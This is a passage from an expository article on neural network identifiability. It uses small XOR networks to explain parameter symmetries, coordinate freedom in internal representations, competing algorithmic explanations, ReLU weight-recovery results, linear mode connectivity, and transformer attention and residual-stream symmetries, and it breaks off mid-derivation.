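# Weight symmetries, the freedom of internal coordinates, and the ambiguity of a neural network's algorithm

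## Three questions a trained network leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes automatically, in small steps, until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to reach its answers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the network's internals, usually as an algorithm simple enough for a person to follow.

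How far that can succeed depends partly on identifiability. The term comes from statistics, where something is identifiable if the stated evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely, up to a stated set of harmless changes. Researchers call neural networks "non-identifiable" for three different reasons. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function. The description of a layer's activity depends on the choice of axes. And two incompatible algorithms can both pass the accepted tests as explanations of a network, even when every weight and activation is known.

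All three questions have more than one answer, so they are easy to confuse, but evidence that settles one can be useless for another. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to illustrate all three.

### A network that computes XOR

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The most common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The function's output is the neuron's activation. The weights and biases, together called the parameters, are fixed after training, while activations change with the input. Neurons between the input and the output form a hidden layer, and the list of their activations on a given input is the layer's representation of that input.

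XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the simplest kind cannot compute it. Two hidden neurons can:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2h2

On the input (0, 0), both hidden neurons output 0, so y is 0. On (0, 1) and (1, 0), the hidden state is (1, 0) and y is 1. On (1, 1), the hidden state is (2, 1) and y is 2 − 2 = 0. Jurafsky and Martin, who take the weights from an earlier textbook, also put a ReLU on the output. Dropping it does not change y on these four inputs, but it will matter later.

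The function a network computes is the rule that gives its output for every possible input, including inputs of no practical interest. This network accepts any pair of real numbers, and it returns 1 on (0.5, 0.5).

### Which weights?

We first hold the function fixed and let the weights vary. Suppose the two hidden neurons are swapped, so that the first computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the second ReLU(x1 + x2), and their outgoing weights are swapped to match. The list of weights changes, but y stays the same for every input.

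We can also leave the order alone and multiply h2's incoming weights and bias by 3. The neuron then computes ReLU(3x1 + 3x2 − 3), which is three times its old activation, because multiplying by 3 doesn't change the sign of ReLU's input, and the sign determines whether ReLU passes it. If we also divide the outgoing weight by 3, from −2 to −2/3, y is again the same for every input. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many weight settings compute this function. A negative factor would not work, because ReLU would then pass the inputs it used to block.

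Changes of this kind are parameter symmetries. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman et al., 2024) defines one as a map on the parameters that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input and every starting value of the parameters. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also lists weaker notions, in which a change of weights need only preserve the output on some of the data, or the average loss.

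The survey by Zhao, Yu and Walters also gives the matching definition of identifiability. A network's parameters are identifiable up to a known group of symmetries if, for every function the architecture can compute, the group connects any two weight settings that compute it. The words "up to" allow for harmless changes, such as reordering neurons. For ReLU networks, the group of reorderings and rescalings sometimes doesn't connect all these settings, and Zhao and colleagues call the symmetries it misses hidden symmetries.

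In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) call artificial networks "almost always non-identifiable" in this sense. The first causes they list are reordering and rescaling.

Opening the file of weights removes this ambiguity, because the file contains only one setting. But the existence of other equivalent settings is still a reason to doubt some claims about the network. Suppose an analyst sees that h2's outgoing weight is −2/3 and h1's is 1, and concludes that h2 matters less. In the original copy of the network, h2's outgoing weight was −2, which is larger in magnitude than h1's, so the analyst's conclusion depended on the choice of units.

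### Which axes?

Next, hold fixed the information in the hidden layer and vary only the way of writing it down. The hidden states are points in a plane with axes h1 and h2, namely (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Someone could lay a second pair of axes over the same plane, turned by 45 degrees:

- u = (h1 − h2)/√2
- v = (h1 + h2)/√2

In these coordinates the points are (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 2.12). No information is lost, since h1 and h2 can be recovered exactly from u and v, and the output, y = (3u − v)/√2, is about as easy to write as before. But the change of coordinates affects which facts look simple. "Both inputs are 1" was the value of a single coordinate, h2, and is now a combination of two, (v − u)/√2.

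Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, encountered this freedom while trying to use the features that a pretrained network extracts from, say, a scan to correct an estimate of a treatment's effect. A layer's information survives any one-to-one transformation, so they call the representation "not identifiable". They worry most about invertible linear transformations, which are rotations, rescalings, reorderings and combinations of these. The network's next layer begins by multiplying the representation by a weight matrix, and a suitable change to that matrix can undo any of these transformations. Statisticians like to assume that only a few features matter. Schulte and colleagues proved that almost every invertible linear transformation destroys this sparsity, so the assumption has no justification unless something fixes the axes.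 *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses the phrase "representational unidentifiability" for the freedom to rotate or reflect the axes.

The output layer can compensate for the 45-degree turn, since weights of 3/√2 on u and −1/√2 on v give the same y. But the turn is not a parameter symmetry of the whole network, because the first layer's neurons can't produce u and v as their activations.

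On the four binary inputs, u is 0 at (0, 0) and 0.71 at the other three. If a ReLU neuron with weights w1 and w2 and bias b computed u, then w1 + b, w2 + b and w1 + w2 + b would all have to equal 0.71, because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged. Both weights would then be 0 and the bias 0.71, so the neuron would also output 0.71 at (0, 0), where it should output 0. Simply rotating the first layer's weights and biases by 45 degrees also fails at (0, 0), where the altered network returns 1.5.

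*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al., 2022) works out which linear changes made before an activation function can be undone by a linear change after it. For ReLU, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) restates the result, these are only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. An observer can still describe a ReLU layer in rotated axes, but the network treats the neuron axes differently from all others, which makes them a privileged basis.

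A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately gives a reason to prefer one set of axes. Without such a nonlinearity, the choice of coordinates remains free, even when all the weights and activations are known.

### Which algorithm?

If we fix a network's weights and its activations on all inputs, in the axes of the neurons, we know the network completely, but what procedure it carries out is still an open question.

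*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits an explanation of a network's behaviour into a "where" and a "what". The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself. The "what" is an algorithm, together with a map from the circuit's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables.

The "where" question is easy to answer for the XOR network. Without h2, the output on the four inputs is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and without h1 it never rises above 0. Removing any single connection also breaks XOR, and no smaller set of parts computes it, so the only circuit is the whole network. The "what" question has at least two possible answers.

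In an arithmetical reading, h1 is the number of inputs that are 1, and h2 is the carry from adding the inputs in binary. The output is the sum minus twice the carry, which leaves the last binary digit. In a logical reading, h1 represents OR (at least one input is 1), which is true whenever h1 is above 0, and h2 represents AND (both inputs are 1). The output is then "OR and not AND".

Both procedures compute XOR, so the network's ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them. The usual next step is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input and, separately, on a source input, then replace part of the base run's internal state with its value from the source run. They make the corresponding replacement in the proposed algorithm and check whether it gives the same output as the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines an algorithm as an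 abstraction of a model, under a given alignment of their variables, when every such pair of interventions gives the same output. Perfect agreement is rare in practice, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the proportion of interventions that agree, called the interchange accuracy.

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy over h1. The hidden state becomes (2, 0), which no binary input produces. The network returns 2. Arithmetic predicts 2 − 0 = 2. Logic predicts 1, since OR holds and AND does not. Interventions on single neurons can reach six states altogether:

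| h1 | h2 | Binary inputs that give this state | Raw output y | Sum minus twice the carry | OR and not AND | Is y above 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | none | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | none | −2 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | none | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If one uses the network as a classifier and counts any y above 0.5 as a 1, both readings are right in all six states. On the raw output, the logical reading fails in three states, predicting 1 where the network gives 2, and 0 where the network gives −2 and −1. Over the 32 single-neuron interventions (16 pairs of base and source, two neurons each), the logical reading's interchange accuracy is 100% with the threshold and 62.5% without it, while the arithmetical reading scores 100% both ways. With the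 output ReLU that Jurafsky and Martin include, the two negative values become 0, and the logical reading still fails only in state (2, 0).

Whether this network is ambiguous therefore depends on the test, and neither test is obviously correct. An explanation of the network's behaviour must account for the difference between 1 and 2 if a further layer uses the numerical value of y, but not if y is only ever compared with 0.5.

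The two readings may not be rivals. OR is the count with 1 and 2 lumped together, so the logical reading might be a less detailed version of the arithmetical one. Méloux and colleagues would take this objection seriously, because they call two explanations incompatible only if both have the same goal and the same way of simplifying but differ in the algorithm they describe or in where they locate it. The general problem remains, though, because in their own experiments they allowed only explanations made of logic gates, all at one level of detail, and still found many conflicting ones for a single small XOR network.

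How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers the realist, who believes a network implements one particular algorithm and wants to find it. The realist needs identifiability, which means evidence that rules out the alternatives. Someone who only wants to predict or steer the network can accept several explanations if they all work.

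### Where the questions overlap

In a purely linear network, any invertible change of the hidden layer's axes is also a parameter symmetry. With no ReLU between the layers, the output is W2W1x, where W1 and W2 are the two layers' weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from W1x to QW1x. The function stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, as both Zhao and colleagues and Braun and colleagues spell out.

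In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, the choice of axes also determines whether a network appears to implement a proposed algorithm. The network computes AND. Its hidden layer rotates the input (x1, x2) by 20 degrees, and its output adds the two hidden values and subtracts 1.8, with a positive result meaning "true". The proposed algorithm stores a copy of each input and then takes their conjunction. One neuron-by-neuron test uses (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first hidden value from the source to the base gives an output of about −0.26, or "false", where the algorithm predicts "true", so the algorithm appears to be wrong. Rotating the hidden plane back by 20 degrees before the replacement gives an output of about 0.08, or "true", and the algorithm passes every test in these rotated axes. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier verdict spurious because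 the neuron axes are an arbitrary choice in a linear network.

One could also fold that turn into the weights. The first layer would then pass its inputs through unchanged, and the output weights would become roughly 1.28 and 0.60. These different weights compute the same function, and the neuron-by-neuron test succeeds on them.

Rotations preserve all distances between hidden states, but some other parameter symmetries change them. Multiplying h2 by 3 in the XOR network moves the hidden state for (1, 1) from (2, 1) to (2, 3), further from the other two hidden states. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines how much such symmetries can change a network's internal geometry without changing its function.

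A last confusion is between one network that fits two descriptions and two networks that work differently. Here is another way to get XOR:

- g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = g1 + g2

This network computes the absolute difference of its inputs. It agrees with the earlier network on all four binary inputs but returns 0 instead of 1 on (0.5, 0.5), so no parameter symmetry connects them. Their hidden states also differ in kind, because the first network maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point and cannot distinguish them afterwards, while this one represents them on separate neurons. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) studies this general kind of comparison across networks. It examines what internal structure different realizations of the same behaviour share, and treats this as a separate question from whether the behaviour determines the weights.

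A person who knows only the XOR truth table cannot tell which of the two networks produced it, but can find out by inspecting the weights. Inspecting h1 and h2 in the same way does not settle the choice between counting and OR until somebody decides whether an output of 2 counts as different from an output of 1.

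## Reordering and rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network

Swapping the XOR network's two hidden neurons left its function unchanged, and so did rescaling one of them. Both changes provably preserve the function of any fully connected ReLU network, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

Write a hidden layer and the weights that read from it as W2 ReLU(W1x + b), where x is the input and b the list of biases. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. ReLU treats each entry separately, so it doesn't matter whether the reordering comes before or after it: ReLU(Pz) = P ReLU(z). Now replace W1 with PW1, b with Pb, and W2 with W2P⁻¹:

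W2P⁻¹ ReLU(PW1x + Pb) = W2P⁻¹P ReLU(W1x + b) = W2 ReLU(W1x + b)

Rescaling uses a diagonal matrix D with positive diagonal entries instead of P, so each neuron gets its own factor. Since ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, ReLU(Dz) = D ReLU(z), and D cancels in the same way as P.

These two changes already produce an enormous number of equivalent networks. Take a small network for classifying handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 118,282 parameters. Each hidden layer has 128! orderings, so the network has (128!)², or roughly 10^431. Each of the 256 hidden neurons also has a free scale factor, so the weights can vary along 256 continuous dimensions without changing the output.

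### Does the function fix the weights?

The harder, converse question is whether two weight settings that compute the same function must be reordered and rescaled copies of each other. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) point out in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* that this matters for interpretability, because an account of a layer's features means more if no essentially different weights could have produced the same function.

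Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, trace the question back to Sussmann (1992), who studied networks with S-shaped activation functions. Sussmann gave conditions under which a minimal network, one whose function no smaller network can compute, has unique weights. Fefferman (1994) studied deep networks with one such activation function, tanh. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, he showed that if two of these networks compute the same function and their weights avoid a few coincidences, the networks have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reorderings and sign flips. Sign flips replace rescaling because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but tanh(3z) is not 3 tanh(z).

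ReLU makes the problem harder because it outputs 0 for all negative inputs. Wherever a neuron outputs 0, the network's output doesn't depend on the exact values of that neuron's incoming weights. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, like the digit network. They proved that every such architecture has weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They compared these settings only with "generic" alternatives, which exclude weights with special coincidences such as exact cancellations.

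### Reading the weights from the bends

A ReLU network's function is piecewise linear and bends only where some neuron switches on or off. In the XOR network, y depends only on the sum s = x1 + x2. It is 0 when s is negative, rises with slope 1 until s reaches 1, and then falls with slope −1. So the bends lie on the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1.

Each line gives one neuron's incoming weights and bias, up to a common factor. Once we choose that factor, the size of the bend gives the outgoing weight. The slope changes by +1 at the first line and by −2 at the second. We still need to determine which side of its line each neuron is active on. If h1 were ReLU(−s) instead of ReLU(s), its output would differ by s, and no other part of the network could make up the difference. Flipping h2, or both neurons, leaves a similar difference. The function therefore determines this network's weights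 up to reordering and positive rescaling.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this idea into an algorithm for deep networks that needs only the ability to choose inputs and observe outputs. A first-layer neuron switches along a hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line in higher dimensions. A deeper neuron's boundary also consists of flat pieces, but it changes direction wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The algorithm goes as follows:

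1. Query the network at points along a long line through input space. Wherever the slope differs between neighbouring pairs of points, subdivide until the bend is located.
2. Repeat the search on many short segments around each bend, and fit a hyperplane to the results.
3. Check whether the function also bends at distant points on that hyperplane. If it does, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron, and its equation gives that neuron's weights and bias up to a factor whose sign is still unknown.
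4. Follow each remaining boundary until it crosses the boundary of a first-layer neuron, and fit a new hyperplane on the far side. The change in direction reveals the weight between the two neurons, because the crossing switches one term in the later neuron's sum on or off.
5. Combine the measurements from all the crossings to find the missing signs. They give many more equations than there are unknowns.
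6. Use the recovered layer to work out the next one.

The algorithm works only if the boundaries of every two connected neurons cross, and if the output visibly bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. Sometimes no method could recover all the weights. Suppose a second-layer neuron is active only on inputs for which a particular first-layer neuron is off. The weight between them then has no effect on the output, and a small change to it is a hidden symmetry. Rolnick and Körding note that networks with extra symmetries fill a positive volume of weight space, so they are not isolated exceptions.

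In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, and the second layer of networks with exactly two hidden layers, to very high accuracy. Some of these networks had learned to classify handwritten digits. The algorithm occasionally missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. It also relies on precise outputs, so the owner of a network can defeat it by adding noise to them.

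Grillo and Montúfar observe that the reconstruction also left a logical gap. It proves uniqueness only among networks that meet its conditions, so a network that violates them might still compute the same function with quite different weights.

### An open set of identifiable networks

Grillo and Montúfar closed this gap in May 2026. They proved that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable weight settings. A setting is identifiable here if every other setting of the same architecture that computes the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy of it.

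The proof first constructs weights whose boundaries cross in all the required places and stay visible in the output. It then uses the pattern of bends to show that any other generic weights that compute the same function must meet the same conditions, so the reconstruction applies to them too. Finally, it discards the functions that non-generic weights can also compute. Many functions remain, because the discarded ones form a set of lower dimension.

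Phuong and Lampert's earlier theorem applies to the digit network, but not to a network with layers of 10, 5, 8 and 3 neurons, because that network widens from 5 to 8 neurons. An earlier result on dimension by Grigsby and colleagues (2023) applies to neither network, because it requires hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

The theorem also determines these architectures' functional dimension, which is the largest number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. Formally, it is the maximum rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, over all weight settings and all finite sets of inputs. Grillo and Montúfar showed that it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For the digit network that is 118,282 − 256 = 118,026. The subtracted dimensions correspond to the scale factors, one for each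 hidden neuron. Reordering doesn't reduce the dimension, because it moves between separate points in weight space.

The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not to the weight settings within one. For each of these architectures, the theorem proves that there is an open set of identifiable settings, meaning that each setting in the set is surrounded by a region of identifiable settings, however small. An open set can be a small fraction of the whole. For example, the numbers between 0 and 0.001 form an open set but make up only a thousandth of the numbers between 0 and 1. The theorem does not prove that almost all settings are identifiable, which would mean that the exceptions have zero volume. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question. They built their examples by hand, from layers whose boundaries are nearly parallel, and the proof does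 not show whether training ends up in such a region.

"Almost all" is false for many architectures, including the digit network. Grillo and Montúfar also found an open set of minimal weight settings that have hidden symmetries. This result requires at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. An open set has positive volume, so neither the identifiable nor the non-identifiable settings are negligible in these architectures.

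The hidden symmetry comes from two neurons that are always active. Suppose the previous layer's activations are p and q, which are never negative because they come out of a ReLU, and the next layer contains

- a = ReLU(p + 2q + 1)
- b = ReLU(2p + q + 1)

ReLU's inputs are never negative here, so both neurons are linear in practice. Suppose the network's two outputs are 3a + b and a. We can change the first neuron's incoming weights so that it computes a′ = a + 0.1b, or 1.2p + 2.1q + 1.1. The outputs stay the same if the next layer computes 3a′ + 0.7b and a′ − 0.1b. A purely linear network allows this same kind of mixing, here confined to two neurons, which is different from reordering or rescaling them.

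In general, any invertible two-by-two matrix close to the identity can mix the pair. Such a matrix has four free entries, two of which correspond to ordinary rescaling, leaving two dimensions of hidden symmetry. One neuron could often replace both if the network has a single output, but generally not if it has two outputs that depend on different combinations of a and b.

We can prove by counting dimensions that these networks can be minimal. In the digit network, the functions computed by networks with such a pair form a set of dimension 118,024. Removing a hidden neuron lowers the functional dimension by at least 138, which is the number of weights into and out of a neuron in the second hidden layer (128 incoming and 10 outgoing). Smaller architectures can therefore compute only a negligible part of this set.

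Other hidden symmetries depend on exact coincidences. If we change the outgoing weight of h2 in the XOR network from −2 to −1, the network computes OR on binary inputs. It also gains a twin, because

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−s) − ReLU(1 − s)

for every s. Both sides have two hidden neurons, with an output bias of 1 on the right. But the neurons on the left respond to inputs that are on, while those on the right respond to inputs that are off. On binary inputs, ReLU(−s) is never active at all, and ReLU(1 − s) is active only on (0, 0). The twin disappears if the outgoing weight is −1.01 instead of −1.

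Even which layer produces a given bend can be ambiguous. The function min(0, max(x2 − x1 + 1, −x2)) bends along three rays that meet at the point (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar give three sets of weights for it. In each set, a different ray comes from the first hidden layer and the other two come from the second.

### Do separately trained networks differ only by symmetry?

Two networks trained from different random starting points almost never compute exactly the same function, so parameter symmetry can rarely account for all of the difference between their weights. The practical question is whether it accounts for most of it.

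Researchers usually test this by averaging the two networks' weights in every proportion from 0% to 100%, which traces a straight line through weight space, and measuring the loss (the average error) along that line. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the mixed network's loss exceeds the average of the two original losses, weighted in the same proportion. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

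Without alignment, the test can fail even for two copies of one network. Averaging the weights of the XOR network with those of a copy in which h1 and h2 are swapped turns both hidden neurons into ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and both outgoing weights into −0.5. The output on the four binary inputs is then 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, whereas XOR requires 0, 1, 1 and 0. Putting the neurons back in the same order before averaging removes the barrier.

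Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that ordinary training finds solutions that all lie in one low-loss region once their neurons are suitably reordered. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) made alignment followed by straight-line interpolation the standard test of this idea, although Singh and Jaggi (2020) had already aligned neurons to merge networks. *Git Re-Basin* offered three ways to find the reordering: match neurons with similar activations, match neurons with similar weights, or adjust the matching to lower the loss of the averaged network. It reached a zero loss barrier between modified ResNets, a type of image classifier.

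For transformers, the architecture behind language models, reordering is not enough. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also allowed rotations of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and accounted for the symmetries of attention heads. They trained small Vision Transformers, which classify images, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, and two small language models of the GPT-2 type on a collection of books. These are the loss barriers they measured:

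| Alignment | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Match activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Match weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only reorderings in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Guessing evenly among CIFAR-10's ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so a barrier of 1.69 means the mixed network has lost most of what the original networks learned. The GPT-2 barrier of 0.41 is low, but it still means that at the worst point on the line, the mixed model gives the correct next word-piece about two thirds of the probability that the original losses imply.

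The learned alignment can't retrain either network, since every change it makes preserves the function. A zero barrier therefore shows that some equivalent copy of one network averages well with the other. The result deserves some caution, though, because the method searches a huge number of copies for the one with the lowest loss near the midpoint, and the barrier test measures that same loss.

### What a low barrier leaves open

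A different approach is to remove the symmetries before training. If neurons were no longer interchangeable, separately trained networks might line up without help. Lim and colleagues built such asymmetric networks by fixing some of the weights in advance, in a different pattern for each neuron. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, investigated when this makes neurons identifiable across training runs, meaning that the same neuron takes on the same role each time. (This is a different question from whether a function determines its weights.)

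Bürgin and colleagues found that fixing the chosen weights at zero removed all exact reordering symmetry but left high barriers between unaligned networks. Alignment still helped about as much as it does for ordinary networks. Fixing the weights at large random values instead removed most of the barriers in simple fully connected networks, and some of them in ResNets, without any alignment.

Their explanation is that a network receives only a small part of its possible inputs. If a neuron has no connection to one pixel, it can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels, so two neurons with different missing connections can still learn the same role. Bürgin and colleagues therefore measure the smallest weights with which a neuron can play a given role on the actual data. Training tends to favour small weights, so a role settles on a particular neuron if other neurons would need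 much larger weights to play it.

They proved that with large fixed weights, the guaranteed gap between neurons scales roughly as √k · m^(−2/k), where k is the number of dimensions in which the data vary and m is the number of neurons. For 64 neurons, this expression is about 0.02 when k is 2, 1.0 when k is 8, and 4.4 when k is 32. In experiments with two pairs of networks for each k, accuracy dropped less where the expression was larger. Training accuracy at the unaligned midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8, and 6.1 for k = 32.

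Lower barriers in such networks don't show that the networks share a mechanism. The fixed weights also limit what the networks can learn, so the barriers may be low partly because the networks had little room to differ. If the trainable part of each neuron is small compared with the fixed part, mixing two networks hardly changes which neurons are active on which inputs, so the layer's output stays close to the average of the two original outputs. Bürgin and colleagues proved a bound of this kind.

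In ordinary networks, alignment also leaves differences between matched neurons. After *Git Re-Basin*, Jordan and colleagues (2022) extended zero-barrier interpolation to ResNets with a more common type of normalization, but they had to recalibrate the averaged network's activations because matched neurons are imperfectly correlated. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of r, their average has (1 + r)/2 times that variance. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, and this loss of variance builds up over many layers. Theus and colleagues also got better results in some tests when they let one neuron correspond to a blend of several, which would not help if the neurons came in exact pairs.

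A barrier of exactly zero would still not show that two networks share an algorithm. The two XOR networks from the previous section make a counterexample. One computes h1 − 2h2, the sum of the inputs minus twice the carry. The other computes g1 + g2, the absolute difference of the inputs. Build a network with all four hidden neurons, and consider two settings of its outgoing weights:

- network A: 1 and −2 on h1 and h2, and 0 on g1 and g2
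- network B: 0 on h1 and h2, and 1 and 1 on g1 and g2

Any mixture of A and B outputs the same mixture of their answers. Both are right on all four binary inputs, so every mixture is right too, and the barrier is zero. But A and B use different neurons and different arithmetic, and they disagree on (0.5, 0.5). The example is artificial because it depends on idle neurons, but it shows that networks with these differences can have a zero barrier, since the barrier measures only the loss on the test data. A high barrier isn't good evidence of different algorithms either, because there is a high barrier between the XOR network and its reordered copy.

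### What reordering and rescaling change

Reordering changes only a neuron's index. "Neuron 37 detects edges" therefore describes one saved file of weights, and applying it to another training run requires first matching the neurons of the two networks.

Rescaling affects more than reordering does, because it changes the norm of a neuron's incoming weights (their overall length as a vector), the size of its activations and its outgoing weights. This can change any ranking by size, as it did for h1 and h2 in the XOR network, and a decision about which weights to delete. The product of a neuron's incoming norm and its outgoing weight stays the same, as does the neuron's contribution to the next layer on every input. A simple remedy is to choose a standard scale. When Rolnick and Körding checked their reconstructions, they scaled each neuron's weights to length 1 and matched up the order before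 comparing them.

Reordering and rescaling don't affect which inputs excite a neuron. A positive factor can't turn an inactive neuron on or change which of two images produces the stronger response. A list of the images that most excite a neuron is therefore the same in all of the digit network's reordered and rescaled copies, once we know which neuron to look at. Hidden symmetries can change this ranking. In the always-active pair, a responds equally to (p, q) = (2, 0) and (0, 1), while a′ responds more strongly to (2, 0), even though the network's outputs are identical in both versions.

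## Rotating the internal coordinates of a transformer

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which limits the routine symmetries of a ReLU network to reordering and rescaling neurons. Large parts of a transformer contain no such function, so their internal coordinates can also be rotated.

A transformer for text keeps one vector, the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test case, this vector has 768 coordinates. An embedding matrix supplies the vector's starting value. In each of the 12 layers, 12 attention heads add outputs that carry information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with one hidden layer, then adds an output computed from that token's vector alone. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

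### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices, Wq, Wk and Wv, to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. In GPT-2 small, each of these vectors has 64 coordinates. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses those weights to average the values. It then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, Wo, and adds the result to the residual stream.

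If x and y are the vectors of two tokens, their score is xᵀWqᵀWk y, apart from a constant factor. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A, and replace Wq with AWq and Wk with (A⁻¹)ᵀWk. The two changes cancel:

(AWq)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀWk = WqᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀWk = WqᵀWk

The same holds with two coordinates. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If A adds the query's second coordinate to its first, the query becomes (3, 2). The matching change subtracts the key's first coordinate from its second, so the key becomes (3, −2) and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5.

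Values have the same freedom. The head applies Wv, takes a weighted average of the results, and then applies Wo. Averaging commutes with any matrix, so replacing Wv with BWv and Wo with WoB⁻¹, for any invertible B, leaves the head's output unchanged.

Each of these matrices has 64² = 4,096 free entries. Van Nierop (2024) calculates in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small therefore have 2 × 64² × 144 = 1,179,648 free dimensions. The true number is a little higher because GPT-2's key biases can also change without affecting the output. They only add the same constant to all of a token's scores, which doesn't change the softmax.

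So "coordinate 17 of the query" has no meaning by itself, even to someone who has all the weights. The products WqᵀWk and WoWv can be studied instead, because they are the same for every choice of A and B. Taking the products loses only the choice of A and B, provided each product has rank 64, the maximum possible. Wq and Wk together have 98,304 entries, while the 768-by-768 matrices of rank 64 form a set of dimension 94,208. The difference, 4,096, is the number of free parameters in A.

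Many newer models, including the Llama series, use rotary position encoding, which removes most of the query-key freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *Gauge Quant* that any further rotation of the queries and keys must commute with all of these rotations. Only separate rotations within each pair do. A head with 64 coordinates therefore has 32 free angles, compared with 2,016 for an unrestricted rotation. If stretching is also allowed, each pair gets a scale factor too, for a total of 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The value-output freedom is unaffected because the encoding isn't applied to the values.

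A head with rotary encoding compares tokens using a different product for each distance between them, with the corresponding rotation between Wqᵀ and Wk. Van Nierop's estimate of 201 million redundant dimensions for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA includes the full query-key freedom, and rotary encoding removes about 83 million of them.

### One rotation for the whole residual stream

The residual stream has a freedom of its own, but it ties all the layers together. Let R be a rotation of the stream's coordinates. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left: the embedding, each head's Wo, and the output matrix of each MLP, along with any biases they add. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by R⁻¹ on the right: Wq, Wk, Wv, the input matrix of each MLP, and the unembedding. The stream then holds Rx wherever it used to hold x, and a reading matrix W receives

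WR⁻¹Rx = Wx

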